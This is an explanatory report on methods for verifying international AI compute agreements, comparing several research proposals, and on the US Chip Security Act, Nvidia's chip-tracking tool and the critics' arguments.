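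Finally, the checks have to work when neither side trusts the other's hardware. The verifier may suspect that the operator's chips produce false reports, and the operator may suspect that the verifier's devices are meant for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on a simple public design for the devices and take apart a random sample. Technicians remove a chip's layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so technicians could save time by working on several copies at once, each to a different depth. The process is expensive and destroys the chips.

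### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified more than 20 verification methods. They combined the strongest into six layers. Each layer, if it worked as intended, could verify compliance with an agreement by itself.

| Layer | What it could catch if the others failed | How an operator might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A job that differs from its declaration, even in small details | Exploit a flaw in the chip or add one at the factory |
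| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared jobs | Encrypt the traffic or keep it where the taps can't see it |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns of declared jobs | Chip time or power use that the declared jobs don't explain | Keep the secret job within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | A violation that troubles someone who knows about it | Use a small, loyal team |
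| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts from people who wouldn't come forward | Choose staff who can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | A violation by a state that refuses to cooperate | Use strong counterintelligence |

The chips' own security features, which could produce workload certificates, offer the most detail but have a poor security record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's products for confidential computing and secure start-up. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

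Network taps and sensors could still work if the chips' security failed, because they are separate devices. A tap between servers might receive 100 gigabytes of data a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record a random sample. Taps between individual chips would capture more, but would require redesigning the hardware that connects the chips. Researchers still need a way to confirm from the recorded data that a cluster ran only its declared job.

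Power readings are less detailed, so the verifier would combine them with reruns to check whether the declared jobs explain all the chips' time. An operator could try to hide work by claiming that its declared jobs ran more slowly than they did. If it reported 30 per cent utilisation for a job that could have run at 50 per cent, it might have used 40 per cent of the reported chip time for something else. The verifier therefore has to estimate how efficiently each job could have run. Baker and colleagues think this layer suits agreements that can tolerate a small amount of hidden computing.

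The other three layers rely on how hard it is to keep a large project secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Encrypted messages may not protect a whistleblower whose government is watching their screen. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit a building the verifier controls, each for the same length of time, so that their employer can't tell who reported something. Employees could also check the declarations about their own work and report anything false.

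Whistleblowers could also expose attacks on the technical layers, because those attacks require rare skills. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could offer most of the leading researchers a safe way to report a violation. But a state might need only a small team, which it could watch closely, and it will need even fewer people if AI takes over more of the engineering.

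If three layers each had an even chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one caught it would be 87.5 per cent. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", which seems optimistic for the three that depend on people, because a state could weaken all three at once by keeping a project within a small, loyal group.

### How ready the layers are

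Baker and colleagues think governments could use whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence with little preparation, though they are unsure how well these would work. They expect operators could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In early 2025, most of the research problems they listed were receiving little or no work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on flexible hardware guarantees, and Longview Philanthropy announced a further $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware-enabled mechanisms.

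They recommend building and piloting the tools, then having the best available security experts attack them, and only then manufacturing them in large numbers. In one early pilot, the UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests using confidential computing.

### The Oxford and MIRI reports

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), deliberately make the problem hard. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. They then judge whether states could verify several kinds of agreement:

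| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
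| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues propose regulating data centres with a form of confidential computing that both sides can verify. States would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres. They would also build a data centre that both sides had checked, where programs could analyse secret information without revealing it. Baker and colleagues similarly combine separate monitoring devices with trusted clusters.

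Harack and colleagues' main political concern is that the openness a state needs to prove compliance may make it less secure. Governments would have to decide how certain they need to be, whether people should examine the evidence or only software, and whether the shared data centre should be in a neutral country. They would also have to choose between checking each other directly and creating an international institution. Baker and colleagues point out that an outside institution may be easier to trust but slower to set up, and would lack a major state's intelligence agencies.

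Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rely more on locating chips and giving inspectors access to them. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart would also track chips from the factory, which they consider more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Export controls could help by keeping chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments would have to agree.

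Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips that mainly serve customers into fixed sets of perhaps 128. Each set's links to the outside would be too slow for training but fast enough to carry a model's answers. Inspectors could check this arrangement without seeing any code.

Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible for many agreements even if states need it very soon, whereas Harack and colleagues don't think states could verify rules on data-centre computing today. They disagree mainly about politics. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement, and argue that letting inspectors in can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues want checks that would work even if governments insisted on keeping their uses of AI secret. If governments refused to open their data centres, Scher and Thiergart's quickest option would be unavailable.

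According to both reports, the more technical methods will take time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of the flexible hardware guarantees in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They expect most of the other approaches to need years of research. The reports aren't entirely independent, since Scher also contributed to the Oxford report. Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, contributed to it too.

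The papers also disagree on smaller points. Harack and colleagues doubt that a state can learn much about a rival's computing without the rival's cooperation, while Baker and colleagues count intelligence gathering as a complete layer of verification, though they are unsure how effective it would be. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, which seems right when a state can choose who knows about a violation.

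### How a cap on training might work

Suppose two rival states, Norland and Sudland, agree that neither will train a model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Norland declares one million H100s, 300,000 for training and 700,000 for serving customers. It also declares each training run but gives Sudland only hashes of the records.

Because the rule covers only training, Sudland doesn't need to know what the 700,000 serving chips are doing for customers. Norland connects them in groups of 128, with only slow links between groups, and Sudland's inspectors check the wiring. At 40 per cent utilisation, one group could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, less than 1/600 of the cap. This protection would be weaker if Norland could train well with very little communication between groups.

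The inspectors then count the chips at each site and compare the total with the chipmakers' delivery records. Norland might combine hidden chips with unexplained time on declared ones, so Sudland follows a suggestion by Baker and colleagues and allows each source of compute only half the cap. Half the cap is a year's use of 40,000 hidden chips, or 13 per cent of the declared training chips' time over that year. Without the slow links, Sudland would have to account for the time of all one million chips and could leave only 4 per cent of it unexplained.

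During the year, Norland declares training runs that total 3.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, none of them above the cap. Sudland reruns random parts of them in a trusted cluster and uses power sensors to look for undeclared work. At 40 per cent utilisation, the declared runs would account for 88 per cent of the training chips' time. The other 12 per cent might be due to faults and restarts, but it would also be enough for 4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of secret training.

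The delivery records, however, list 1,050,000 chips, 50,000 more than the inspectors counted. Those 50,000 chips could perform another 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, which would bring the possible secret total to about 1.07 × 10<sup>27</sup>, just above the cap. Sudland asks for an explanation, and Norland replies that the missing chips broke. But at the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent that Avellar and Grunewald cite, only about 4,500 of a million chips would break in a year.

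Baker and colleagues list what a verifier could do next, in order of severity: investigate the suspicious sites more closely, demand more intrusive checks, ask the operator to switch off some of its clusters, or impose a partial penalty. Sudland starts with an investigation. It interviews warehouse staff and inspects their site, where it finds 30,000 of the chips in crates. Inspectors run a short calculation on a sample of the chips to make sure they aren't replicas.

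The 20,000 chips still missing could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, so the possible secret total falls to 6.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Sudland might reasonably close the case for now, but it would have to keep track of the missing chips, because they could continue a secret run the following year. The decision also depends on the assumption that any secret training used 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the total could be twice as high, about 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and Sudland would have to keep investigating.

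### What carries over from nuclear arms control

Baker and colleagues based their framework on the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that a state's declarations are correct and complete. Other nuclear procedures could also work for data centres. Officials from the host state can accompany inspectors, who read the monitoring equipment on site so that the equipment never has to send data out. Inspectors can check a building's design during construction for hidden rooms. If a nuclear facility's records are inconsistent, the IAEA may remeasure all the material there, much as Sudland might recount Norland's chips.

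The IAEA mainly reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council and leaves punishment to governments. It has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, which supports Baker and colleagues' decision to include intelligence in their system.

Harack and colleagues also cite nuclear history as a reason to develop verification tools before anyone has agreed to a treaty. New ways of verifying missiles near the end of the Cold War gave negotiators more options and eventually helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. AI verification has had much less time to develop, since governments only began paying close attention to advanced AI in 2023.

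Secrets are harder to protect in AI than in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union could tell each other where their nuclear bases were without giving away any weapons, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Missile inspectors can learn a great deal by counting missiles, but this risk means AI inspectors need tools such as trusted clusters.

The other big difference is that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't keep a particular ability out of reach forever, but they think it could give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

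### Calls for cooperation in 2026

In September 2026, after weeks of calls from prominent figures in technology and politics for stricter AI rules, the United States and China announced a new dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments described these plans in nearly identical terms, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and China's State Council called it AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

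Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to set up a way of notifying each other about incidents, not comprehensive rules for AI. Such a channel would be much less than an agreement with inspections. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

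A warning channel depends on each side reporting its own accidents, so it can't reveal a violation that one side wants to hide. But it could help create some of what a verifier would need. Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share and probably employ technical staff to handle them. Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research that recommends a permanent commission where states can resolve ambiguous findings. Regular talks could develop into such a commission.

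On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the warning channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they agreed on common tests, a later agreement could restrict models by what they can do instead of only by how much computation went into them.

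## How governments, chipmakers and critics responded

Governments have gone further with location checks than with any other method of verifying how AI chips are used. The main example is the Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to stop smugglers from diverting exported chips to China. On 4 December 2026, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

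### From a new bill to the defence bill

In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence. Foster, a Democrat, had designed computer chips during his career as a physicist. He said much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

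Foster joined the Republican Bill Huizenga and others in introducing the Chip Security Act in the House that month, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported AI chips. It also required the department to study two more intrusive ideas: ways to verify a chip's workload and ways to alter illegally obtained chips.

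The House Rules Committee's July 2025 redraft of the *Chip Security Act* extended the deadline to a year and appears to have removed both studies. That month, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location checks. According to Transformer, trade associations including the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to ask for a full technical review before Congress legislated.

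The committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

A measure with committee support can still be left out of the defence bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority.

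*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added momentum to a bipartisan push for chip rules in the defence bill. According to the roundup, Huang acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. It says she had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and that Huang resigned but returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board.

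On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill's supporters needed, shortly before his committee questioned Huang in public. Eastland's unnamed sources said that the Chip Security Act and two companion bills had undergone "minimal changes". The companion bills would restrict chip sales to China and exports of chipmaking machines.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December, and congressional leaders had not released its final wording. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in that bill because he wanted more defence spending and continued funding for the Iran war.

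### What the bill would require

The most recent full text to become public is one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June. It would require exporters to secure data-centre AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" that lets officials verify whether anyone has diverted them. Commerce could accept any of these:

- **Inspections.** Somebody periodically audits or counts the chips at the approved site.
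- **Company certification.** An American company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable confirms that it can account for all its chips. An American company would have to show that it keeps secure control of them, including during repair and disposal.
- **Ping-based checks.** The chip answers a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
- **Other methods.** Commerce may accept anything that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

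Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company might comply without timed pings, while a little-known buyer in a country with a smuggling problem might need both pings and inspections. This flexibility also addresses the trade associations' complaint that many data centres have no internet connection, since those sites could use inspections or certification.

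The deadlines are long for such a fast-growing industry. This is how they would fall if the June text became law on the last day of 2026:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports which methods it plans to require | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| The requirement takes effect | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce reviews possible improvements | 2 years | December 2028 |
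| Commerce may make the improvements compulsory | 2 years after the review | December 2030 |

If the world's stock of AI chips kept tripling each year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, about two-thirds of the chips in existence at the end of 2027 would have gone on sale that year, before the requirement had to take effect. The text is unclear on whether exporters would have to add checks to chips they had already shipped.

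In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the delays and points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An operator that knew the date could bring the missing chips back, or borrow others, before the inspector arrived. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but she is right about the wording. Random selection and short notice were central to the inspection schemes that Shavit and the think tanks proposed, and Commerce would have to add them to its rules because the bill doesn't require them.

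The main duty has also become weaker. According to Rehman, the committee's March 2026 version required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's recommendations. It also lets Commerce waive the rules if they would harm American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if other export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

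### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia said in 2025, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way past a system's security controls, and a kill switch lets somebody disable a device remotely. Nvidia also argued that all secret backdoors are "dangerous vulnerabilities that need to be eliminated", as Taipei Times (2025) reported.

The bill's supporters reply that a location check is none of these things. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that the chip's owner would openly control the software, which could report the chip's rough position without reading the customer's data or stopping the chip. This argument works well for a timed reply, which needs only a signature and a clock, but poorly for the renewable licences and guarantee processors that some researchers have proposed, because those are designed to restrict what an owner can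 do.

The Action Fund overstates the bill's effect when it says that the bill forbids kill switches. Since July 2025, the bill has included a clause under which nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a feature that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) Under the June text, the Act also doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. These clauses limit what Commerce must do under the Act, but they don't prohibit Nvidia from adding a kill switch, and another clause preserves any powers Commerce has under other laws.

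The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington group, compares the bill to the Clipper chip. The US National Security Agency developed that chip in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while leaving the government a way to decrypt them. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it the following year. Only one commercial phone included the chip, and political support for it collapsed.

Supporters answer that the Clipper chip needed special hardware, used secret algorithms and was meant to expose private messages, whereas a software location check would need no special hardware or secret algorithms and would not be meant to expose messages. They are right that the main difference is that a flaw in the Clipper system threatened the secrecy it was sold to provide. The comparison fitted the original bill better, because that bill would have required the Commerce Department to study ways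 of altering smuggled chips, and the center feared this would lead to kill switches in hospitals and power stations.

The center argues more modestly that attackers who found a flaw in the location software might learn where sensitive systems are, because Nvidia sells the same chips to American and allied governments. That concern still applies, although the June text wouldn't cover chips in the United States and tells Commerce to prioritize reducing security risks when it considers later improvements. Allied governments would still have to trust the software or ask for inspections instead.

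### Whether the checks would work

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) described the proposed mechanisms as complex, costly and "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the industry is asking for proof at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it. It also quotes Nvidia as saying that software to verify location was "technically feasible to develop".

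Foster says Nvidia was more positive in private. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which summarised the interview, reported that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster cosponsors the bill, so his recollection alone is weak evidence.

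By December 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025).

The industry's objection was stronger against the first version of the bill, which set a deadline of 180 days. Major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. A software update might take as little as six months, according to an IAPS estimate cited by Transformer. The revised bill extended the deadline to a year and ruled out compulsory hardware changes, which met much of the practical objection but gave up the stronger protection that new hardware might offer.

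The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also calls timed checks unreliable for finding a precise position. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but the center raises the harder problem of ownership. A correct location wouldn't show whether a chip in Singapore belongs to Google or to a shell company that trains models for a Chinese developer.

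### Nvidia's own tracking tool

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. The company presented it mainly as a way for data-centre operators to spot faults, hot spots and badly configured software. A program on each server reads telemetry from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TRT World reported before the launch that customers would install the software themselves and that the tool would use confidential-computing features to estimate location.

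On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to face House members in private, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Commerce Department auditors could then use the companies' Fleet Intelligence records to see which chips they have and where. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery and create the post of chief compliance officer, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

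Nvidia had long resisted tighter controls, so this was a clear change of course. Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, noted that the company was now open to supporting limits on exports to American adversaries, and suggested that its new rule might ease some lawmakers' concerns. Scott approved the Chip Security Act three days after the announcement, so the voluntary measure did not keep the bill out of the defence package.

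The new rule has several gaps:

- Nvidia gave no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that it disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for companies that don't comply.
- It applies to neoclouds, while smugglers often buy through shell companies that later disappear.
- The software works with three generations of chip but provides signed proof of identity only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 and H200 belong to the older generation, Hopper, so the tool's reports about them would probably be easier to fake.

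Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, far more than any academic test, which weakens the claim that tracking is untested. That is still less than a quarter of the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The owners of the covered chips also agreed to use the software, so the deployment does not test how well it works against an owner who is trying to cheat.

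### Beijing's reaction and the choice of chips

China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia in 2025 whether its chips contained backdoors that could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denied that they did. According to Transformer, the proposed tracking law appears to have contributed to the regulator's concerns.

A timed reply doesn't give anyone access to a customer's work, but a foreign government can't easily confirm that Nvidia's software does nothing else. A Chinese buyer would face the same difficulty as a Chinese verifier under a treaty, since an American company designs the chip, signs the firmware and holds the records. Publishing the software's source code, as Nvidia has done for the program that collects telemetry, removes part of the problem, but outsiders still couldn't inspect the firmware or the chip itself.

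Some American critics worry that other countries will draw the same conclusion as Beijing. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would look like deeper US control over American AI technology. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits an early draft with excluding consumer devices and postponing the most intrusive measures, but warns that badly designed rules could erode the trust that American chipmakers' dominance depends on. Buyers who lost that trust might turn to China's Huawei, though in 2025 its chips were still far behind Nvidia's in quality and volume.

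Supporters argue that if officials can't tell where chips go, their main alternative is to block sales to whole regions, which also pushes buyers towards Chinese suppliers. In June 2026 six companies told congressional leaders that verification would bring faster export approvals and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The bill's June text asks the Commerce Department to recommend where export rules could become more flexible for chips with verification mechanisms, but it doesn't promise exporters anything in return for adding them.

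Neither side has shown how buyers would behave. A customer whose only other choice is no Nvidia chip would probably accept tracking, at least while Chinese alternatives are much slower. The risk to Nvidia will grow as those alternatives improve, and China is trying to make its own chips whether or not this bill passes. Nvidia's requirement for overseas neoclouds may provide the first useful evidence, because customers in Malaysia and Singapore will have to decide whether to accept it.

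### Surveillance and concentrated power

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that companies would hold the location data and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But under the June text, Commerce could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and could require anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips to supply the information. This surveillance would cover the chips and their owners, not the computations run on them. A list of who has large numbers of AI chips, and where, would still be valuable to spies and commercial rivals.

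A company that collected telemetry such as power draw from its customers' chips, even if only to find faulty hardware, might be able to recognise training, as Rahman and Tajdari did. A timed reply contains no such readings, so the narrow check that Congress proposed looks better for privacy than the broader monitoring that Nvidia markets as a convenience.

A tracking system also gives power to whoever runs it. When Nvidia runs the system, the company that profits from each sale also gathers the evidence about where the chip went. Under the Act, the Commerce Department would decide which checks to accept, which companies to trust and when to grant a waiver. Certification would be easiest for large American cloud companies, and smaller foreign competitors might face the more expensive inspections.

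The Megaspeed case shows the danger of relying on one agency. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce restricted exports to Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026, after the scandal became public. Officials already suspected smuggling, so better location data might have strengthened their case but couldn't have made them act sooner.

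Governments can also make tracking less relevant by changing which chip exports they allow. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, almost twice as many as smugglers are thought to have brought into China in the previous two years. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its shipments of H200s to China.

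Chinese developers can also rent restricted chips in other countries without importing any. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this in November 2026, and Congress was considering legislation to support it. To enforce such a rule, a government has to know who is using a chip and perhaps what they are running on it. The Chip Security Act leaves both matters to other laws.

### Which proposals reached law or products

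If the defence bill passes with the June wording, timed location checks will be the first of the researchers' technical methods for verifying AI chips named in American law. More ambitious proposals have made little progress with Congress or Nvidia.

| Proposal | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Nvidia's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies to landmark servers | An option that Commerce may require | Optional location software, now compulsory for some overseas clouds |
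| A register of chips | Commerce may keep one | Inventories of chips enrolled in Fleet Intelligence |
| Random inspections | Periodic inspections are an option | Site checks after delivery |
| Verifying workloads | Not mentioned | No announced tool for regulators |
| Renewable licences or kill switches | Not required | Publicly opposed to kill switches |

The Act also has no provisions for weight snapshots, compute meters or proof of training, partly because it addresses smuggling and those methods check what an operator did with chips it is allowed to have. Commerce could still look into workload checks, since the June text requires it to study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

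It is harder to show that researchers caused the measures that did get through. The bill's phrase "trusted landmark server" closely matches the design that Brass and Aarne published at IAPS in 2024. Their report is a plausible source, but the similarity doesn't prove that the drafters used it, and IAPS is a think tank building on academic methods for locating internet users. According to Asianet Newsable, Congress's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says the bill grew out of its own report on DeepSeek's use of restricted Nvidia chips.

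Dates rule out some other explanations. CSET published its comparison of location methods in September 2026, more than a year after inspections, certification and pings appeared together in the July 2025 redraft. Foster spoke at FAR.AI's conference in the summer of 2025, but he had already described his plan to Reuters in May. His talk shows that he was in contact with researchers but doesn't establish that they gave him the idea.

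In one documented citation, an opponent, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, pointed to two January 2024 reports from RAND and CNAS as evidence that policymakers might require kill switches. RAND had proposed renewable licences and limits on connections between chips, and CNAS had proposed similar controls. By July 2025 the bill's drafters had apparently dropped the study of ways to disable smuggled chips and added the clause about kill switches. The center's criticism and the industry's lobbying may have contributed, but no public record shows which arguments persuaded them.

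The link between researchers and policy is easier to document in Europe, where Rishi Bommasani, of Stanford's transparency index, helped write the code of practice for the AI Act. In the United States, the June text would require the Commerce Department to consult academics and federally funded research centres on which checks to adopt.

Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips, with the licence verified before a chip could connect. That would be much closer to the renewable licences that RAND proposed. It would also revive the dispute over kill switches, because a government could stop owners from using their chips by refusing permission to connect.
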